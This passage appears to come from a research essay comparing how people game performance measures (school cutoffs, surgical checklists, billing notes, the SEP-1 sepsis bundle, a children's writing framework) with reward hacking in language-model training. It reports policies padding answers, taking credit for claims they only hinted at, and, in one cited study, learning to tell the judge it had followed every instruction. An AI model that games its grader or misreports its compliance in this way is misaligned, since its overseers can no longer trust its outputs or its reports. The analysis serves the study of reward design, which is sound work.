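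In *Left Behind By Design* (2007 working paper, final version 2010), Neal and Schanzenbach looked for this pattern in Chicago. They compared fifth graders who took the state test after the law took effect with the previous year's fifth graders who had similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle of the range did noticeably better in reading and mathematics than their earlier counterparts. The weakest pupils did no better, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Sixth graders showed a related pattern after Chicago introduced a similar local system in 1996.

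Teachers have described what they did, which we can't tell from the scores. In slides on the work, Neal and Schanzenbach cite Booher-Jennings's interviews with teachers in Texas and quote a teacher from a press report: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher's school also crossed off the kids who were certain to pass and concentrated on the rest.

Another explanation is that the weakest pupils needed help that takes more than a year to work, so they might have gained nothing even if teachers had tried equally hard with everyone. The result may also not hold everywhere. *Accountability Incentives* (Springer, 2008) found that in another state, schools at risk of sanctions raised the scores of pupils below the mark without visibly harming the strongest. But the Chicago pattern is what the arithmetic predicts, and it appeared under two separate systems.

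This did not require anyone in Chicago to falsify anything. The pupils in the middle did learn more, or at least scored higher. The yes-or-no mark affected which children benefited, and moving it to 180 would have given teachers a reason to focus on a different group.

### Ticked boxes in the operating room

In 2008, the World Health Organization released a surgical safety checklist with 19 items and three pauses: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the site of the operation. In the first trial, at eight hospitals around the world, Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Health authorities soon began to require the checklist and to ask hospitals how often they used it.

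The checklist records were not reliable. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at an American hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pause before the first cut every time. On average, teams carried out 4 of the pause's 13 steps, and no team did all 13. Nearly every team confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, but most of the other steps were often missing. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations at five English hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them and the final pause in only 9%. When teams held the earlier pause, they covered all the required information about half the time.

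Counting a checklist as complete only when every step is done, as US sepsis measures do for treatment, wouldn't have solved this problem. The hospital's record already showed every step as done. The staff whose work the flag measured had set it themselves, and it was wrong.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after the checklist was adopted across the province. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and reported use was close to universal.

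| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither the change in deaths nor the change in complications was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a 20% drop in the odds of death, which would be a worthwhile benefit. They make a drop in complications of more than about 10% unlikely, whereas the first trial found a drop of more than a third.

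One explanation is that staff filled in the checklist without doing the checks, but Urbach and colleagues didn't observe any operations. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with than some in the first trial, many already had similar routines, and three months may be too short for habits to change. A Norwegian trial suggests the checklist works when teams really use it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in random order, with training, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In a Dutch hospital, van Klei and colleagues (2012) found lower death rates only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. That evidence is weaker because staff may skip steps in the most urgent cases, where patients are more likely to die anyway.

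### Notes written for the bill

American billing rules rewarded documentation more directly. From the 1990s, the fee for an office visit depended on its level, from 1 to 5, and the level depended partly on counting items in the doctor's note. For a returning patient, a level 4 visit required two of the following:

- a detailed history, with at least four facts about the current problem, questions about at least two body systems, and one item of past, family or social history
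- a detailed examination, with at least 12 listed items under the 1997 version of the rules
- a medical decision of at least moderate complexity

A doctor could therefore reach level 4 through the history and examination alone, however simple the decision, although Medicare also required the work to be medically necessary. Software made these easy items even easier to complete, because a template can insert a normal examination of a dozen body parts with one click.

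Rule and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center*, found that the median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In 2018, doctors and their staff typed less than a third of the text directly, and the rest came from templates or copying. Downing, Bates and Longhurst (2018) reported that American notes were nearly four times as long as those written in other countries with the same software. The software alone can't explain the difference. American doctors also face more lawsuits and more demands from insurers.

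In January 2021 the rules for office visits dropped the counts, and the billing level now depends on the complexity of the decision or the total time spent. Apathy and colleagues (2022), in *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change*, followed about 300,000 clinicians at 389 organizations and found no meaningful change in note length. The clinicians did bill for slightly more high-level visits, so they had noticed the new rules. This suggests that the counts were not the main reason notes were long.

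British general practitioners recorded much less care soon after payment for it stopped, while American doctors kept writing long notes. This is probably because a diabetic foot check takes several minutes each time, so it lapses when nobody pays for it, whereas keeping an existing note template takes no effort. Apathy and colleagues studied only the first months, and the counts still applied to hospital visits until 2023, so notes may have shortened later. Still, their result suggests that removing a bad incentive may not undo the behavior it encouraged.

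### Learning to meet criteria

*Assessment as Learning?* (Torrance, 2007) describes something similar among students in British colleges, schools and workplace training. Courses had published increasingly detailed criteria so that students would know what to aim for. Torrance interviewed students and tutors and found that tutors broke the criteria into small tasks, read drafts, pointed out what was missing and let students try again. More students stayed on their courses and passed. Torrance argues that "criteria compliance" had come to replace learning, because the tutors did much of the thinking about what good work required.

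Torrance did not compare these students with similar ones on courses with vaguer criteria, or test what they could do unaided. For a trainee electrician, meeting a detailed list of competences may be most of what matters, and some who passed would have failed under the old system for reasons unrelated to their ability. In the experiment by McIlroy and colleagues, medical students adapted to whichever kind of score they expected, which is firmer evidence that assessment changes what people do. Torrance describes how this can happen with everyone acting in good faith. The cycle of drafting, getting feedback on missing items and resubmitting also looks much like training on a rubric.

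### Doctors, teachers and language models

Professional norms are the most obvious difference between these people and a policy under training. Bevan and Hood divide service providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, "honest triers" neither advertise failures nor hide them, "reactive gamers" share the system's goals but cheat when they have reason and opportunity, and "rational maniacs" reject the goals and conceal what they do. Only the last two types game a target, though Bevan and Hood warn that honest people may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game too.

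Norms probably help explain why care that earned no payment kept improving in England. A trained policy's closest equivalent is the penalty for drifting from the original model, but that penalty protected medical decisions well only when it was strong enough to block most learning.

Extra work also takes people more effort than it takes models. A doctor who spends five minutes on a paid check has five fewer for something else, unless the practice hires a nurse. A model can add another paragraph with almost no effort until it reaches the length limit. People therefore tend to neglect unlisted work because they run out of time, while models tend to obscure it with added text. American doctors' notes resemble model answers in this respect because templates let doctors add text with almost no effort.

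People also need fewer attempts. Doctors and teachers can read the rules and work out the best response before anyone scores them, whereas a policy that never sees the rubric has to learn what scores well by trial and error. The policy makes up for this by making many more attempts. A medical practice gets one payment result a year, and neglect was clear in the third year. In one set of the medical runs described earlier, more than half of the loss in appropriateness came within 50 training steps, or about 25,600 scored responses.

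Foresight can also make people hold back. Bevan and Hood describe Soviet factory directors who beat their production plans by 5% but never by 25%, because this year's output would become next year's target. GRPO gives a policy no similar incentive to limit its score.

Both people and models neglect qualities that aren't listed, and both sometimes meet the form of a requirement without its substance. The neglect looks much milder in people, whose results on unlisted qualities were a few percentage points below a rising trend, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison. The hospital that recorded every checklist as complete and the model that gets credit for a claim it only hinted at both earned a flag that a closer look would remove. Doctors who fill notes with templates and models that add easy advice earn their flags correctly, but without necessarily improving the care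 or the answer.

Crowding at a cutoff is well established only in people. GRPO training does concentrate on borderline cases, much as the teachers did when they crossed off the hopeless pupils, because it learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score. If a single yes-or-no criterion determines the reward, a policy that passes 1% or 99% of the time gets mixed scores in only about 8% of groups of eight responses, while one that passes half the time gets them in nearly all groups. It is harder to tell whether a policy's responses also bunch just past the judge's cutoff, as the ambulance times did, because most training studies record only the yes-or-no verdicts.

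## Do all-or-nothing rules resist gaming?

Governments have also scored hospitals and schools by all-or-nothing rules, which give credit only to work that meets every item, so doing well on one item can't make up for failing another. The best-known case for such rules, *All-or-none measurement raises the bar on performance* (Nolan and Berwick, 2006), argues that patients in hospitals and clinics need every step of a treatment and that averages hide how few patients get them all.

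Suppose a treatment has five steps, and a hospital carries out each step for 90% of patients. The average is 90%, which sounds good. But if the steps are independent, the share of patients who get all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The share of patients who get complete care can't be worked out from the average. It is 90% if the same patients miss every step, but only 50% if no patient misses more than one. Counting complete cases also makes progress near the top easier to see. Raising each step from 90% to 95% adds 5 points to the average but 18 points to the share of complete care, which reaches 77%.

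Nolan and Berwick wanted the rule to expose faults in how hospitals organize care, so that hospitals would fix them. They did not expect it to work by making doctors more diligent. "Trying harder is not the answer," they wrote in a reply to critics, *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006). Exposing those faults is a good reason to calculate the figure, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a government attaches consequences to it.

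### Sepsis care in American hospitals

Sepsis is a failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. In October 2015 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began requiring hospitals to report a measure called SEP-1. A case counts as a success only if the patient received every step that applied. Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, set out the steps:

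| Step | Deadline | Patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate, a sign of poor blood flow | 3 hours | all |
| Take blood cultures | 3 hours | all |
| Give antibiotics | 3 hours | all |
| Give 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight | 3 hours | those with low blood pressure or lactate of at least 4 mmol/L |
| Measure lactate again | 6 hours | those whose first result was above 2 mmol/L |
| Give drugs that raise blood pressure | 6 hours | those in septic shock whose pressure stays low |
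| Record a second check of the circulation | 6 hours | those in septic shock |

Timing starts when the patient's record shows a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation and a failing organ, all within six hours. Hospital staff review up to 20 cases a month and may stop reading a record at the first missed step. A patient who got antibiotics five minutes late therefore counts the same as one who got no treatment.

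In *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes*, Barbash, Davis and colleagues (2021) studied 54,225 visits to 11 hospitals in the University of Pittsburgh's system. They projected pre-SEP-1 trends forward to the end of 2017 and compared the projections with what happened.

| Outcome | Difference from trend, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lactate measured within 3 hours | +23.7 |
| Antibiotics within 3 hours | +4.7 |
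| Full dose of fluid within 3 hours | +3.4 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | no change |
| Admission to intensive care | +2.0 |
| Deaths in hospital | +0.1 |

Lactate blood testing increased far more than any treatment did. An all-or-nothing rule is supposed to direct effort to the step most often missed, which may have been lactate testing, but testing is also one of the easiest steps to add. The hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts, ready-made order sets and documentation reminders. Jeremy Kahn, the study's senior author, told UPMC (2021) that running a test in order to report it doesn't help unless doctors also act on the result.

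SEP-1 could have prevented almost a quarter of the predicted deaths without the study detecting it. The trend predicted that 3.9% of the group would die, and the margin of error on SEP-1's effect ran from 0.9 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.1 more. Sharma (2021) raises the same caution in *Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes*. The Pittsburgh hospitals had also worked on sepsis for years, so they may have had less left to gain than others.

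Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) found much the same in a larger study, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, which followed 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. The share of patients who had a lactate test within 24 hours rose from 62% before SEP-1 to 78% after it, while the share who died in hospital or were discharged to a hospice was 20.3% before and 20.4% after. Deaths in hospital alone fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospices rose by about as much. Here too, the adjusted estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect in either direction.

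### Does complete care save lives?

Defenders of SEP-1 rely on a different comparison, between patients who got every step and patients who didn't. *Effects of Compliance With the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes* (Townsend, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) used reports from 3,241 hospitals to match 122,870 patients who had complete care with the same number of similar patients who did not. Within 30 days, 21.8% of the patients with complete care had died, compared with 27.5% of the others. With stricter matching, the gap narrowed from 5.7 percentage points to 4.1. If complete care caused even the smaller gap, it would prevent about one death for every 25 patients.

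But the rule itself makes patients who get complete care different from those who don't. A patient with mild sepsis may need only three steps, while one in septic shock may need all seven. If staff carry out each step 95% of the time, the mild patient gets complete care in 86% of cases and the patient in shock in 70%. The patient in shock is also more likely to die, whatever the staff do. Complete care would then seem to save lives even if none of the steps had any effect. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* that, among the septic shock patients Townsend and colleagues studied, 38% of those who got complete six-hour care died, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

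Rhee and colleagues tested this explanation by having clinicians read the full records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. They looked for complications that databases usually miss, such as confusion, urgent bedside procedures or a second acute illness. The table gives the odds of death with complete care relative to incomplete care, so a figure below 1 favors complete care.

| Differences taken into account | Relative odds of death |
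|---|---|
| None except the hospital | 0.60 |
| Age and existing illnesses | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also the severity of the illness | 0.86 |
| Also the complications found in the records | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit shrank as the comparison became fairer, and then disappeared. With only 81 deaths, the true value of the last figure could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.91, so the study can't show that complete care is useless, but it does show that differences in case difficulty can easily look like a benefit of complete care.

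The steps probably differ in value as well. *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality* (Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues, 2020) examined four of them separately in 6,404 patients. Among people who arrived with sepsis, a lactate test within three hours was associated with 7.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients, though the true figure could be as low as 0.5. The full set of steps made no detectable difference to deaths. If the test itself saved that many lives, the 16-point rise in testing across the 114 hospitals should have cut deaths by about 1.2 points. No such fall appeared, though the comparison is rough because the two studies timed the test differently. Early testing may have been a sign of an attentive team, and requiring the test doesn't make a team more attentive.

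Ford and colleagues reviewed 17 studies. Five of the 12 that compared patients found a benefit from complete care. Of the five that compared periods before and after SEP-1, one found a benefit, but that study didn't account for the earlier trend in deaths. None of the 17 had a low risk of bias. The evidence suggests that SEP-1 changed what hospitals did, mostly by increasing testing, and that any effect on survival was too small or too uncertain for these studies to find.

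Medicare has nevertheless tied more of hospitals' pay to SEP-1. Its value-based purchasing program holds back 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money by score. Quality Reporting Center (2024), a Medicare support service, lists SEP-1 as an addition for payments in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. It joined five infection measures in a safety group worth 25% of the score, so it accounts for about 4% of the total at a hospital that reports all six. Hospitals can earn partial credit, even though individual cases can't. Under the federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a hospital with at least 25 cases earns from 1 to 9 points if its success rate falls between a threshold and a benchmark.

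The measure remains in use. Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) introduced hospitals to a new version in May. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a July summary from the agency that runs Medicare, does not list SEP-1 among the measures being removed. From fiscal 2030, Medicare will also penalize hospitals for excess readmissions after sepsis. In 2023, six professional societies called for replacing SEP-1 with outcome measures. The patient group Sepsis Alliance wants to keep SEP-1 alongside such measures, as the only national check on whether patients get timely treatment.

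Hospitals have meanwhile become better at passing. The first published national average, based on cases from 2017, was 49% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital Compare spotlights hospitals’ sepsis performance*). In the year to June 2025, 25 hospitals scored 95 or above (Bean, 2026, *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores*). Those scores don't measure how many patients survived.

### Writing at age 11 in England

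English primary schools tried a similar rule for assessing children's writing. Until 2015, teachers had instead given each 11-year-old the national level whose description best fitted the child's writing. The Commission on Assessment Without Levels objected that year that a child could reach a level this way despite serious gaps in knowledge, which is close to Nolan and Berwick's complaint about averages.

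The Standards and Testing Agency, the government body responsible for school tests, issued an interim framework for 2016 with three standards: working towards the expected standard, working at it, and working at greater depth. To award a standard, a teacher needed evidence that the child consistently met every statement in it and in the standards below it. Teachers called this "secure fit", in contrast to the earlier "best fit".

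The statements for the expected standard covered both broad qualities of writing and small technical details. One asked for atmosphere, and for dialogue that conveyed character and moved the story along. Another asked for passive verbs and modal verbs such as "might" and "should". A single statement on punctuation covered inverted commas, commas and parentheses, and also required some correct use of semicolons, dashes, colons and hyphens. Others covered spelling and handwriting. Read literally, the framework could fail a child for a missing hyphen just as it could for a story without any atmosphere. Many of the statements included qualifiers such as "mostly" and "some", but the rule that combined them had no such qualifier.

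Critics often pointed out that a dyslexic child who wrote vividly could miss the expected standard because of spelling alone. In the official measure of pupils' progress, "working towards" counted as 91 points and the expected standard as 103, so a school lost the same 12 points for a child who failed one statement as for a child who failed most of them.

Teachers also complained that they had to plan writing around the list. A child who had written a good story without a passive verb or a semicolon had to write another piece that contained them. In May 2017 the House of Commons Education Committee concluded that the assessment emphasized technical features too much and composition and creativity too little. In *Teaching Bad Writing* (2019), Barrs argued that the curriculum and its assessment had encouraged children to write overloaded prose that displayed grammatical features for their own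 sake.

This criticism is plausible, and it resembles what happened to models that earned points by mentioning things. But it is a judgment by experienced readers, with no comparison group of children taught the same curriculum under a different rule. Much of the problem may come from the list, since a weighted sum of the same statements would also have rewarded a semicolon. The all-or-nothing rule made the semicolon mandatory, however good the rest of the child's writing was.

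The Department for Education proposed a change in March 2017, after teachers told it that the rule was too rigid and that one weakness could hide a child's overall ability. Under the 2017/18 framework, writing was still expected to meet all the statements, but teachers could use discretion when a particular weakness would prevent an accurate judgment, and their overall judgment took precedence. This extra discretion applied only to writing. The agency also made the statements on grammar, punctuation and spelling less prescriptive, put more emphasis on composition, and added a statement about awareness of the reader.

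In official results, the share of children at the expected standard did not jump when the rule changed. It was 74% in 2016, 76% in 2017 and 78% in 2018, though the Department warned against comparing 2018 directly with earlier years. This may be because few children had been failing on a single statement, or because teachers had already been reading "mostly" and "some" generously for children they thought deserved to pass. If teachers were doing this, the strict rule had moved their discretion from the overall verdict, where a moderator could see it, to the reading of each statement. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show whether the writing improved.

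### Where the pressure goes

Under both schemes, failing a single item, even a trivial one, meant losing credit for all the others, and each added item made this more likely. In SEP-1, a case fails if the doctor rechecks the patient's circulation but doesn't record it.

An all-or-nothing rule does the most harm when a required item is wrong for the patient. Among the failed cases that Rhee and colleagues reviewed, the most common reason for failure was too little fluid, at 31%. Sharma lists patients whom the required dose may harm, including those with unrecognized heart failure or a severely narrowed heart valve. Doctors may therefore have been right to give less fluid in some of the failed cases.

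The rule also gives little reward for improving to anyone far from passing. With five independent steps, as before, a hospital that carries out each one half the time gives complete care to 3% of patients, and raising one step from 50% to 60% adds only 0.6 percentage points. A hospital that manages four steps at 95% and raises the fifth from 85% to 95% gains 8.1 points, about 13 times as much for an improvement of the same size. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) point to weighted averages, which give partial credit, for measuring care on a continuum and finding the worst performers.

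The same thing happens within a single case. Once the antibiotics are late, completing the remaining steps can't raise the hospital's score, although the patient still needs them. Doctors presumably continue out of professional duty, but the scoring rule adds no incentive to do so, just as Stigler's thief had no incentive to stop at five dollars.

In model training, this weakness means that the policy often has nothing to learn from. If a policy meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 4% of its responses meet all 30, and 71% of groups of eight responses contain none that pass. The single-group version of ProRubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave no training signal in most batches but still matched the original on appropriateness, so the main harm there may have been wasted computation.

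The judge's mistakes also matter, though less obviously. Suppose a list has nine items, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the items the work meets and wrongly accepts 10% of those it doesn't.

| Work | Average score as an equal-weight sum | Chance of passing an all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all nine items | 0.95 | 63% |
| Misses one | 0.86 | 7% |
| Misses three | 0.67 | 0.07% |

More than a third of flawless work fails because the judge gets a single item wrong. But poor work almost never passes by luck, since the judge would have to miss every fault. An all-or-nothing rule therefore protects well against scattered false credit, which would add points to a summed score.

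An all-or-nothing rule's resistance to gaming depends on the judge's errors being independent across items. A trick that sways the judge on every item at once defeats it. He et al. trained their policy on an all-or-nothing reward, and it still learned to mislead the judge by saying it had followed all the instructions. The strict rule made this trick more valuable because it earned full credit instead of a few points.

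When people can't easily meet every item, they can also try to change which cases count. SEP-1 leaves a lot of room for this. Ford and colleagues report that in almost two thirds of cases, reviewers disagree about when the clock started, and moving the start by half an hour can turn a failure into a success. A doctor's note of possible septic shock can add required steps, so leaving the phrase out can make it easier for the case to pass. None of these studies measured how often people exploit this, and much of the disagreement may be honest.

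Even an honest effort to find more sepsis can make a hospital's results look better. A lactate level above 2 counts as a sign of organ failure under SEP-1, so more testing finds more cases, many of them mild. If a hospital has 100 cases and 20 deaths, then finds 25 milder cases with one death among them, its death rate falls from 20% to 16.8% even though no patient's outcome improved. Rhee and colleagues avoided this in their 2021 study by defining sepsis with the same clinical signs throughout and leaving lactate out of the definition.

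In the writing assessment, teachers judged their own pupils, chose which pieces of work to use, and decided how much help a child could have before the work no longer counted as independent. Local authorities checked the judgments at no fewer than a quarter of schools each year. The choice of evidence could therefore produce the kind of crowding seen in ambulance times, without anyone altering a child's work.

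### When the rule is sound

These problems mostly disappear when a surgical team prepares to operate. Before the first cut, the team must have the right patient, the right operation and the right side of the body. There are only three items, a colleague can check each one, and getting two right can't make up for getting the third wrong. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct item 1% of the time, flawless preparation still passes about 97% of the time.

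An all-or-nothing rule suits work like this, which has few items, all of them necessary and reliably judged. SEP-1 is a poor fit because it requires fluid that some patients shouldn't have, and because reviewers can't agree on when the clock starts. The 2016 writing framework had too many items, and good writing can do without several of them. For the rule to work in training, the policy must also pass some of the time.

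An author can test whether an item is necessary by imagining otherwise excellent work that lacks only that item. If a competent judge would still reject the work, then missing that item can be grounds for automatic rejection. A judge would reject an otherwise excellent reply that doesn't send a hard-to-wake toddler for medical care, but wouldn't reject a moving story because it has no semicolon.
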